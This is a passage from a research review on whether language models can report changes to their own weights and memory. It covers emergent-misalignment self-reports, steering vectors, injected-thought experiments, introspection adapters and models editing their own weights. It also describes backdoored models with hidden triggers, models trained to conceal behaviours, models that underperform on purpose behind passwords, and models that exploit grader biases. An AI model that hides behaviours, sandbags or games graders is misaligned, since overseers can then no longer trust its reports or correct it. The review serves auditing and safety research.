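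Anietta Weckauff, who worked on that study, found a larger gap a few months later. For *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material. They then asked each version 150 times whether a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system fitted it better. The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet with ten attempts at each test question, these last three versions gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

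Weckauff and colleagues attribute the agreement in the first three versions to the character that a model plays. A model that learns to give reckless advice becomes more likely to answer as a reckless character would, and such a character would call itself misaligned. The model can do this without access to its internal states. In the other three versions, harmful behaviour spread but the model's self-description mostly did not change to match. A preliminary analysis of activations supports the idea that behaviour and self-assessment can change separately. In every version, the direction that tracked harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction that tracked self-assessment, so training can move a model along one and hardly at all along the other.

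Weckauff and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Bozoukov and colleagues, whose Qwen model, after training on insecure code, described its code correctly in more than 80% of answers. But Bozoukov and colleagues asked their model about its code, while Weckauff and colleagues asked theirs what kind of system it was. Perhaps a model can describe the narrow habit it practised but not the broader behaviour that developed from it. This is only a guess, because the two groups used different versions of Qwen.

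### One direction added to every input

Why would fine-tuning on lotteries change the answer to a question about oneself? Most of these experiments on open models used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it:

h = (W + (α/r) BA) x

Here r is the rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, and the formula becomes

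h = Wx + α (a·x) b

A rank-1 LoRA update has the same form as the fast-weight programmer's additive write, with a as the key and b as the value. Whatever the input, it can only add a multiple of b.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that larger LoRAs do much the same. They trained LoRAs of rank 64, which could add many different directions, on one layer of Gemma 3 12B. They recorded what the LoRA added on 20 tokens of a training example and on 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along one line. For a model trained to choose safely, the words closest to that direction included "cautious", "lowering" and terms for reduction in Chinese and Russian, though an unrelated word, "clarinet", ranked tenth.

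The comparison ignored whether an addition pointed forwards or backwards along the line, so by itself it does not show that the LoRA did the same thing to every text. A better test is to remove the LoRA and add one fixed vector to the activations instead, a method called steering. Bozoukov and colleagues did this in all their settings. They took one vector from the changes the LoRA made to the activations and trained another from scratch. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model described its trained behaviour correctly.

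| What changed in the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA of rank 32, all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| LoRA of rank 1, one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| One vector taken from the rank-1 LoRA | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| One vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

A single fixed vector reproduces the self-reports almost completely. Wang and colleagues propose what they call a fuzzy hypothesis, that the original model already represents concepts such as risk and uses them in many tasks. Fine-tuning would then push the activations along the existing direction for risk, which would change both the lottery the model chooses and how it describes itself when asked.

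A toy example shows how a change learned from gambles can affect how a model processes an unrelated question. Each input has three entries. The first is 1 for every text, the second is 1 only if the text offers a gamble, and the third is 1 only if it asks the model about itself. A gamble is then (1, 1, 0) and a question about the model is (1, 0, 1). Gradient steps move the key a along the training inputs, so after training only on gambles, the key a points along (1, 1, 0). If a equals (1, 1, 0), its dot product is 2 with a gamble and 1 with the question about the model, so the question gets half as much of b as a gamble does. Nothing in the training data discouraged this, because every example was a gamble.

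The vectors are specific to each behaviour. Bozoukov and colleagues trained one copy of a model on risky choices and another on insecure code, and found little in common between the two vectors. Adding the vector from one setting produced correct self-descriptions in the other in only 10% to 22% of answers. So fine-tuning produces a separate self-description for each behaviour rather than a general capacity for self-knowledge, and the same vector may well produce both the behaviour and its description.

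These reports depend on the internal state, since adding the vector changes the answer while the visible text stays the same. But they are weaker than they sound, because a model that leans towards risk will choose the word "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety for the same reason it chooses the risky lottery. Its answer is correct and checkable, but doesn't come from any record of its training.

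### The opposite prediction for a memory with keys

If reports of this kind depend on a change that applies to every input, a memory that responds only to particular keys should behave differently. In the toy case, if the key were (0, 1, 0), a gamble would still get the full addition, but the question about the model would get none. The model would choose the risky lottery but, when asked, report no preference for risk.

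Key-value memories tend towards keys that overlap little, because overlap causes interference and the outer loop can reduce it by making the slow weights produce more distinct keys. But the same kind of overlap lets a fine-tuned habit show up in a model's self-description. So the better a memory separates its items, the less of its content should reach a general question. For example, a request for a satay recipe may retrieve the user's peanut allergy, while a question about what the model has learned about her retrieves nothing. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

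Some evidence on this comes from slow weights. In another task that Wang and colleagues studied, a model learns the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and then has to name the real city behind the code. They could produce the effect by adding a vector only at the codename's tokens, which works like an entry stored under a key. The test questions supply that key because they contain the codename. Plunkett's questions also supply a key, the character's name. The same vector added to every input could hardly hold 500 random weights, so the models probably retrieved Macbeth's weights because the question named him.

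Backdoors are the hardest case because the behaviour appears only with a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose riskily when the trigger was present and safely otherwise. It learned this almost perfectly, but did worse than the original model when asked about the backdoor. Betley and colleagues had got better results, so the evidence conflicts. In Wang's experiment, adding a fixed vector at the same position, with or without the trigger, was enough to produce the conditional behaviour, apparently by changing what the model attended to. The vector was also present when the model was asked about the backdoor, and the model still failed to report the backdoor. Information may need to be present in the activations for a model to report it, but its presence is not enough.

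End-to-end test-time training should be closer to fine-tuning, because its fast weights mostly store recurring patterns and are applied to every input. If so, a model that had read a long, gloomy novel could come to describe itself as gloomy but be unable to say who died in chapter two, though this too is a prediction.

### Judging whether an earlier word was intended

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed activations instead of weights, using Claude models made by his employer, Anthropic. He recorded a model's activations as it was about to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a vector for that word. He could then add the vector to the model's activations while it was doing something else. In one experiment, he told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether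 it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a source report. The model read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind. Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer, and in the next turn asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model normally called it an accident. When he had added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the sentence, before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it.

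One control added the vector for a random other word, and was meant to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect. Another added the right vector later, on the tokens of the question about intention, and had no similar effect. The text was the same throughout, so the judgement must depend on activations that the model computed before the word appeared, which attention can reach through its cache. It remains open whether these activations amount to a plan to say a particular word or only a sense of what the sentence brings to mind. The effect was strongest a little past the middle of the network, while the detection of injected thoughts peaked about two thirds of the way through, and Lindsey concludes that models use several mechanisms.

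The model seems to decide whether it produced a word itself by checking whether the word fits what it was computing just before. This usually gives the right answer, but altering the earlier activations can make the model give a false answer and an explanation for it. The check also requires the earlier activations to be stored separately, and a fast-weight memory does not keep them separate once the tokens have left the attention window. The check should therefore be much harder for a model that relies on such a memory, although Lindsey's experiments did not include such models.

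Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, the model must not have inferred it from its own earlier output, and the model must have registered the state internally before putting it into words. As an example of failing the fourth condition, he describes a model that researchers steer towards the word "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about" and, when it needs a noun, adds "love". He says he has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition. Fine-tuned models that describe themselves correctly meet the first three, but the steering results give good reason to doubt that they meet the fourth, because steering towards "risk" works much like steering towards "love".

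### The objections of 2026

The strongest evidence against trusting self-descriptions comes from models that nobody had fine-tuned for the purpose. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models behave in nine evaluations, on topics such as bias, lying under pressure and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the evaluation of giving in, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and a model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer in that subject. They asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

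The correlation between a model's answers about itself and its behaviour was 0.04 when the model had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it saw the exact test items. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well (0.28), and the average of what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35). A model's answers fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). The largest models did not do detectably better. Putting the question in the second person mainly made the answers more flattering, with models placing their own rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower than those of a generic agent.

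In the capability test, there was almost nothing particular to each model for it to know. The models found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. In the tests of agents working under a company's policy, the share was as high as 97%, but the models did no better.

This objection does not affect the central results of Betley or Plunkett. A model could not infer from general knowledge of AI systems that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and the models without fine-tuning, which had the same general knowledge, failed. The objection does apply to a further result of Plunkett and colleagues. For 100 new characters without any fine-tuned preferences, the weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.46 and 0.40, even before they practised reporting. Ordinary ideas about which cereal Jean Valjean would like could produce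 both the choices and the reports. The objection also weakens the proposal of Vaugrante and colleagues to question models about their own safety during and after fine-tuning, at least where the training did not produce one strong habit. A useful control would be to ask the misaligned model about AI systems in general. If it rated all of them as more harmful, its self-rating would not be specific to itself.

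Blandfort and Pawar suggest why the two bodies of evidence differ. A property of the answer to one prompt is present in the forward pass that produces the answer, and training can teach the model to report it. How often a model gives in across hundreds of conversations is not present in any single forward pass, but a steering vector for risk is present in all of them. On this account, both results fit the rule that a model can describe what is in its activations when it is asked. An item stored in a fast-weight memory does not enter the activations until a query retrieves it.

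They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour the records covered, but the training also changed how they behaved, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, challenge experiments on activations. In one line of work, a model sees sentences with labels computed from its own activations and has to predict the label for a new sentence. Researchers had taken above-chance accuracy as a sign that the model monitors its internal states. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input embeddings, the word vectors before any layer has processed them, and these did about as well as the models. When they shuffled the labels before defining the direction to be tracked, so that the meaning of a sentence no longer predicted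 its label, the models' accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the most common label.

Singh and colleagues then extended Lindsey's experiment on injected thoughts. To his two conditions, injection and no injection, they added a third, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could detect injections, as Claude had, but when they could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, they often attributed the manipulated prompts to injection too. When they could also answer that the text had been manipulated, Llama was near chance and mostly chose injection, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. A model that merely notices something odd would behave like this. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so their results weaken his interpretation of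 the 20% but don't show that it is wrong for Claude.

They did not rerun the experiment on intended words. That result is harder to explain by the model noticing something odd, because the injection made an odd word look normal. Their more general argument does apply to it. Every answer a model gives is a readout of its activations, including the judgement that a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They argue that to show introspection in a strong sense, researchers would need to find a separate process inside the model that monitors the one producing the answer, and behavioural tests cannot do this. Comparing a word with earlier activations may be an ordinary readout too.

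The argument about surface cues does not apply to the fine-tuned models, because the original and fine-tuned models answer the same question differently. The argument about strong introspection does apply to all of them, but it matters less for the use of a memory. A user with an allergy needs the model's statement to be correct and to come from what it stored, whether or not a second process was monitoring the first.

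### How fine-tuning differs from writing to fast weights

The fine-tuned models were trained on far more examples of each behaviour than a fast-weight memory gets. Vaugrante and colleagues trained their models on 800 trivia answers three times over, and every example pushed the weights in the same direction. Even Macbeth's five numbers were learned from 50 choices. A fast-weight memory usually processes a passage once, so only a mood or topic that runs through a whole document provides anything close to that many examples.

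A fine-tuned change also lasts beyond a single text, so Plunkett and colleagues could ask about each character in ten separate, empty context windows, where the model could not infer its answer from earlier answers. Fast weights normally last for one text, so the question has to come in that text. The model may then infer the answer from words in the window, and it may write the question into its memory. To ask in an empty window, an experimenter has to copy the fast weights over to it.

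Which layers change also affects how well a model can report the change. In Gemma 3 12B, for which Wang and colleagues count 46 layers, a LoRA on a single layer produced self-reports about risk best between about layers 20 and 30. For the codenamed functions, only early and middle layers worked. A LoRA on all the layers, trained on the same examples, left the model almost unable to describe the functions or name the cities, probably because it overfitted. End-to-end test-time training changes the last quarter of the blocks, which would begin at about layer 35 in a network of that depth. If the pattern carries over, its fast weights come too late in the network for the remaining layers to turn a change into a description. The TTT layers and Titans are better placed because they can have a memory in every block.

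Finally, the training objectives differ. Fine-tuning on lotteries or bad advice trains the model's own answers, and so changes the character it plays, which is what a question about the model asks about. The inner loop of a fast-weight model learns from a text that anyone may have written. A reckless gambler's diary should teach the fast weights what gamblers write, but the model need not become reckless or call itself so. It should instead be able to report a fact about the diary, which neither Betley's models nor Vaugrante's had to do.

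## October 2025 to November 2026: training and equipping models to read weight changes

When Plunkett and colleagues trained their models to report some characters' preferences, the reports about other characters improved too. This suggested that a model might learn reporting as a general skill. From late 2025, researchers tried to train models directly to report changes in slow weights, and in 2026 one group gave a model its own weight files to work on.

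### One adapter for many changed copies

The first method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, comes from *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Researchers who interpret a network often have no known correct answer to check their interpretation against. Goel and colleagues made the weight changes themselves, so they knew the right description in advance.

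They start from a description, such as a fondness for Harry Potter. Another language model answers ordinary questions in the manner of a Harry Potter fan, and fine-tuning on those answers changes the base weights W by some amount δ. They repeat this for thousands of descriptions, which gives changes δ₁, δ₂ and so on with known descriptions y₁, y₂ and so on. Then they train a single LoRA, A, across all the copies, with the loss

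L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | question; W + δᵢ + A)

Gradient steps change only A. Finally, the researchers add A to a copy not used in training and ask it the same question. Because A and the question are the same for every copy, the model can determine which description to give only from δᵢ.

Since the order of addition doesn't matter, W + A can also be seen as one interpreting model that receives each δ as an addition to its weights. This partly avoids the problem that a forward pass never takes weights as an input, although δ still acts only by multiplying activations.

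In the first setting, each of 4,760 copies was trained to mention a particular topic only when the user's message began with a certain code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100 by asking, "What topic were you trained on?" In the second setting, each copy learned from 100 invented news stories that spread the content of one headline over many sentences without stating it, and the model had to give the headline. Another model scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).

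| Method | Topic, Qwen3-4B | Topic, Gemma 3 4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twenty questions, second model guesses | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Adapter trained on the same kind of change | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Adapter trained on the other kind | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

The topic result is more impressive because the question did not contain the secret code. An outsider who asked Qwen3-4B twenty questions did as well (4.73) only when every question began with the code. An easier way to get the headlines is to have a copy write a story from its training prompt and a second model summarise it. These summaries scored 3.65 and 4.11.

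Some of the wrong answers are plausible, and a reader can't tell from the text that they are wrong. One copy had learned from stories about a coalition that got armed officers removed from schools. With the adapter, it described a coalition that got school uniforms removed.

The last row of the table shows the most serious failure. The adapter for topics could not describe headlines, and the adapter for headlines could not describe topics, although the matching adapter showed that the information was in the weight changes. Performance also fell to 2.75 on copies of Qwen3-4B that had all their weights fine-tuned without LoRA, but it stayed at 4.58 on Gemma 3 4B.

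Even after training on the task, the adapter could not report the code that triggered a topic, getting none of 100 right in any of five models. Goel and colleagues compare this to a program that prints "yes" when a scrambled version of its input matches a stored string. The program's possible outputs are easy to list, but the input that produces "yes" is hard to find. They call this explanation partly speculative.

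The LoRA formula suggests a related reason. These were rank-1 LoRAs, which add (a·x) b to a layer's output. The vector b enters the activations, where later layers can turn it into words. The key a does not enter them, because the network uses it only to compute a·x, a single number. This explanation is simplified, since the model had a LoRA on every layer, but it fits the results. The model could report what the change added but not what triggered it.

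The formula also shows how one adapter could work for thousands of topics. In the earlier toy case, a habit stored under the key (0, 1, 0) had no effect on a question about the model, whose vector was (1, 0, 1), because their dot product is 0. If an adapter in an earlier layer adds (0, 1, 0) to the question's vector, the dot product becomes 1 and the model adds b in full. The adapter doesn't need to contain any information about b. This is a guess, since Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter acts mainly on weights or on activations. One result supports it. The adapter still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character that never appeared in its training, so it can't depend on the wording of the code.

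### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, set out to fix the lack of transfer. They used larger models and a much wider range of behaviours, and added a second training stage. They consider model size the most important of these changes.

They built 682 copies in eight categories, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B. For most categories, they instructed the base model to show a behaviour, had a judge model discard answers that did not show it, and fine-tuned a copy on the rest. Each label is a first-person sentence, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead." To stop the adapter from using accidental clues, they removed answers that stated the rule openly and mixed in ordinary conversations.

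The labels describe the behaviour the researchers intended, which a copy does not always show. In one category, only 6% to 15% of a copy's examples showed the behaviour, and some of these copies never showed it in tests. Shenoy and colleagues kept these copies because leaving them out made little difference.

After the first round of training, the model still invented behaviours. The researchers therefore ran the adapter on a tenth of the copies they had held back, had a judge score each report from 1 to 10, and trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports.

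With the adapter, the rate of correct reports on held-out copies from the training categories rose from 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 77.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Without it, the rate stayed under 10% at every size. Training an adapter for Qwen3-14B on seven categories instead of one also raised its average rate of correct reports, over different choices of categories, from 20.5% to 64.4%.

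Transfer to unfamiliar models was weaker. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to confess. On these, the adapter for Qwen3-14B improved from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving. With Llama 3.3 70B, an investigating agent that could use the adapter identified 59% of the hidden behaviours, against 53% with the next-best tool. The agent had ten guesses per model, so this result measures the adapter's usefulness to an auditor more than the accuracy of a single report.

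Two other tests had results similar to the failure with secret codes. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of them, the adapter's reports led at least once to a correct guess that the model complied with harmful requests, but no report mentioned a cipher. Another model had learned dozens of ways to exploit the biases of an automatic grader. It admitted to 16 of 52 with the adapter and 2 without it, but never said that it was trying to please the grader. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to produce.

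The adapter was also better at reporting changes than permanent traits. It reported two behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they entered a model after the adapter's training. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviours had been in the model throughout that training, though both were 0% without an adapter.

### Drawn out or translated

Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the model can already describe itself and that the adapter only brings out this ability. Their main evidence comes from testing progressively smaller adapters on Qwen3-14B. The smallest adds one fixed vector, the same for every token and every copy, to the activations at layer 20. It raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter.

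If two copies of a model receive the same fixed vector and the same question, and each correctly describes a different behaviour, the difference must come from the copies. A rank-1 LoRA on one layer, which can vary only how strongly it adds a single vector, reached 68.9% of the full adapter's score. Neither the fixed vector nor the rank-1 LoRA is large enough to store a dictionary that translates weight changes into descriptions.

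But the ratio of 2.38 does not prove that the reports vary with the copies' actual behaviours. Suppose there are 20 equally common behaviours, and only 2% of answers are right without an adapter because most copies call themselves ordinary assistants. A vector that made every copy claim one of the 20 at random would be right 5% of the time, 2.5 times as often, without helping any copy identify its own behaviour. Scoring each copy's reports against the descriptions of other copies could rule this out, but the appendix that gives the ratio does not include such a check. Random guessing is a much less likely explanation for the full adapter's 77.3%.

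The researchers also looked at which words lay closest to the activations at each layer, for a copy trained to attach safety warnings to its sentences. Words about hazards and protective gear appeared in some layers without the adapter but faded before the end, whereas with the adapter they lasted to the final layer. This is what we would expect if the adapter draws out information already present in the copy. But the analysis covers one behaviour and compares only runs with and without the adapter, so words about safety might come up whenever an assistant describes itself.

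Other results show that the adapter's training also shapes what is reported. Adding a category of harmless personas to that training lowered the reports of harmful AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%, although the copies had not changed. On two models that the UK AI Security Institute built to underperform on purpose, the adapter produced sentences such as "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included". The idea of underperforming was right, but the subject and the password came from the adapter's training set. On the unmodified base model, many of the reported behaviours were inventions drawn from that set.

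Goel's results are the clearest evidence against a ready-made ability to report weight changes. The same headline copies scored 4.22 with one adapter and 1.25 with another, so the information was available even when the model failed to report it. The content of a report probably comes from the copy, while the adapter determines what kind of change the model looks for and how it phrases the report. If the real change is of another kind, the model gives the nearest description that the adapter learned. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in a strict sense.

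### Changes nobody intended

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the behaviour in advance. But fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also unintentionally weaken its refusals. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters to report such side effects.

They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They gave each version and its base model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and a judge model scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The label is the measured difference between the two models' scores. For example, if the base model averages 1.50 on fraud and the fine-tuned version 1.75, the correct report is "slightly riskier". Unlike the labels of Shenoy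 and colleagues, this label describes the model's behavior.

The adapter trained on nine categories and about 80% of the models. The researchers split the models by the account that uploaded them, so that closely related models would not appear in both training and testing. The table gives averages over eight scores. Four are accuracies, and four use a measure that counts rare and common labels equally.

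| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuned model asked directly | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Classifier trained on the activations | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

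The reports generalise to new models or to new categories, but barely to both at once. When both are new, the standard adapter's average is less than two points above that of always giving the most common label. On whether the model became safer, riskier or neither, the adapter was less accurate than that baseline, at 47.0% against 48.4% for Qwen and 43.6% against 51.0% for Gemma. The delta-aware adapter, the group's own design, did better, at 56.3% for Qwen and 51.9% for Gemma. The test set holds a tenth of the models, about 21 across both families, so small differences mean little.

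The classifier did about as well as the adapters. Its success shows that the activations contain information about the shift, but not that the model is better placed to read it than an outside program like the classifier. Singh and colleagues made the same objection to other experiments on introspection. Unlike the classifier, an adapter can write a report in sentences. In a second test, models with either adapter wrote better free-form reports than the same models without one, in all six combinations of model family and test condition.

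The delta-aware design matters most for fast weights. In an ordinary fine-tuned layer with a standard adapter BA, the output is

h = Wx + δx + BAx

so the layers above receive only a sum, and cannot tell what the base model contributed from what fine-tuning added. The delta-aware adapter keeps the two apart before it combines them:

h = Wx + B [A₁ N(Wx) ; A₂ N(δx)]

N rescales each vector, and the semicolon places the two results side by side, so the model receives the change's effect on the current input separately. When Yoshida and colleagues fed the sum to both branches instead, the score for the five labels on new Qwen models and new categories fell from 32.5 to 17.5. They also swapped activations between models that had shifted in opposite directions, at the point where the model was about to say "safer" or "riskier". Swapping δx moved the answer further towards the other model's in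 their design than in the standard one. In both designs, however, the strongest effects came from the base weights' outputs in late feed-forward layers, so most of the judgement forms in the ordinary network.

### Weights as data

A model can also learn about its weights by inspecting the files directly, as an engineer would. In the preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (19 November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 models their own weights, their graded answers to mathematics problems and a Python workspace. A model could compute with the weights, replace them, read its activations on chosen texts, and test an edited copy against the original on the same problems. It could run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times. The workspace blocked gradients and any kind of training.

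The 27-billion-parameter model saw from its graded answers that most of its failures were answers that never ended. In one session, it averaged the activations at layer 8 over 20 answers that finished and 20 that ran out of space, and took the direction u between the two averages. It then weakened that direction by 5% in both of the layer's output matrices:

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

This raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each, from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later set of eight sessions, the software also tested each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points. Every session started from the original weights, so that gain came from a single edit.

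That edit added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer, and fewer answers then ran out of space. These layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, a kind of fast-weight memory. A longer time step in these layers normally makes old content fade faster, so the model probably made its own fast weights lose old content sooner. If so, it changed the slow weights that control a fast-weight memory without reading anything the memory held.

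The smaller models failed under the same rules. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and only 10% of its code ran. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights, kept going although its tests showed it was solving nothing, and withdrew at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues call this an ability that emerges with scale, but four sizes of one model family and a few sessions are weak evidence for a general rule. The 6.6-point gain has also been measured only in the group's own runs.

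In another task, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion model with strong noise, so the copy could not solve anything. The model first guessed wrongly from the copy's activations that the fault was in the early layers. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical one and found a ratio of 1,397 at layer 30. Capping the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices raised the copy's score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the layer-30 matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

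In all of this work, the model inspected weights from the outside. The undamaged model studied the damaged copy. When the model worked on its own weights, it concluded from graded answers, which anyone could read, that its reasoning was sound but did not finish. Any program that ran the measurements would have gotten the same numbers. Fan and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which a stronger model edited a smaller one in much the same way. To test whether self-knowledge helped, researchers would have to compare how well a model edits itself with how well it edits another model of the same size.

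The experiment shows that a model given weights as data can correctly diagnose a fault in them and describe it in words. It does not show that the model could have reported the fault without the files.

### What would have to change for fast weights

All four groups worked on slow weights, which, unlike fast weights, stay the same long enough for researchers to train thousands of copies or for a model to spend hours on tests.

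To train an adapter for fast weights, researchers could replace each fine-tuned copy with the state of a memory after it has read a text they wrote, so they would know the correct label. Making these examples would take little computing. Goel and colleagues needed about 29 seconds on one graphics processor to make a copy with a hidden topic, while a memory state needs only one reading. But the software would have to save that state and keep it fixed while the model answers the question. The adapter would also have to be added after the reading, because an adapter present during reading alters the keys and values, and so alters what the memory stores. With slow weights, W + δ + A is the same in any order.

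The training texts would need to contain the kind of information the adapter will later have to report. An adapter for topics could not report headlines, so one that learned to report the mood of a novel should not be expected to report a peanut allergy mentioned once. The failure with secret codes could also recur, because an additive memory, like a rank-1 LoRA, adds only its values to the activations and never its keys. An adapter could learn to send a query that matches many keys, but the memory would then return the sum of their values. To answer an open question such as "What do you remember about me?", the model would probably have to send a series of narrower queries. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* comes close to this kind of training, but it trains the slow weights that build the memory instead of an adapter that reads it afterwards.

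The delta-aware design looks easier to carry over. In-Place TTT adds its write ΔW to an existing matrix, so the software could compute Wx and ΔWx separately with one extra multiplication. End-to-end TTT would also need to keep its starting weights and subtract them. The model would then have a separate signal for what the current text has changed, which it doesn't get from ordinary fast weights. Producing the labels would take the most work. Yoshida and colleagues ran 1,523 requests for each model, and for a memory they would have to start each request from a saved copy of the same state.

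A model would need different tools to inspect its fast weights as files. Fan and colleagues' workspace offered the slow weights and the activations, but not the running matrices that the linear-attention layers build up while reading. A model with a saved copy of those matrices could find a damaged one by its extreme values, but it could not find a stored item such as an allergy that way. It would have to guess the item, use its slow weights to turn the guess into a key, and check whether the memory responds more strongly to that key than to an unrelated one. If the inspecting model also had fast weights, reading the log of its own work would keep changing them, so it would need a frozen copy to study. It would receive its findings as ordinary text in its context window.

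## 2026: testing fast-weight memory directly, and self-knowledge in models that keep learning

Researchers have trained models to report changes to their slow weights, but nobody seems to have tested whether a model can report what its fast-weight memory holds. Four searches of preprints on 4 December 2026 found no such experiment on a TTT or Titans-type model. The searches did not cover blogs, forums or news, so an informal attempt may exist. The closest published experiment is the small Titans test in *Facts as First Class Objects*, in which the model had to complete facts or pick them from a list. It included no question about where a fact came from and no check on whether the stored facts changed the model's other behavior.

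Research on other problems has already produced most of what a proper test needs, including standards for showing that a memory does anything useful.

### Lower loss and usable memory

Researchers usually demonstrate test-time training by letting a model update itself on a passage and then measuring how well it predicts the next one. The two passages share a topic, names and vocabulary, so the model can improve by picking those up, without storing any fact in a form it could use elsewhere. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept these results as good evidence of better prediction, but object to people citing them as evidence that an assistant could remember its user.

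Song and colleagues grade the evidence on three levels. At the lowest, a model predicts or performs better on text close to what it has just read. At the middle level, there are signs that information has entered the model, such as a higher probability for the right answer once the text is gone, or success at finding a hidden item. At the highest, something the model encountered once must change what it does later, without the original text. This change should survive rewording and delay, be overridden by a correction, and not affect unrelated behaviour. Song and colleagues also want a comparison with a system that keeps the same information as text.

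They applied this scale to 24 papers available by April 2026. They placed TTT layers, LaCT, In-Place TTT and end-to-end TTT at the lowest level, and most of the remaining evidence did not reach the highest. Another version of the paper, *Deployment-Memory LLM Test-Time Training Should Require Behavioral Evidence Beyond Perplexity*, presents the scale as a standard for reviewers.

Their own experiment used ordinary Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model read a sentence containing an invented access code and took one gradient step on a LoRA. The researchers then removed the sentence and asked for the code. The correct code became more probable in all three models, but none produced it in any of 48 attempts, whether the question was direct, reworded or delayed.

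The two findings are consistent. In the smallest model, the loss on the answer fell by 0.67, which roughly doubles a probability (e^0.67 ≈ 1.95). If the probability of a word in the code rises from 1% to 2%, a model that always outputs the likeliest word will still choose a different word.

A stronger update made the smallest model recall the code in 35 of 48 direct questions and 26 of 48 reworded ones. But the model then passed only 14 of 144 checks on unrelated behaviour, compared with 141 before. Corrections also failed with the one-step update, after which the model gave neither the old code nor the corrected one in any of 72 cases. A text memory that replaced the old entry gave only the corrected code in 68 of the 72 cases and both codes in the other four. Text memory can also fail. A keyword search found the right sentence every time in an easy version but never ranked it first once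 the researchers added reworded decoys.

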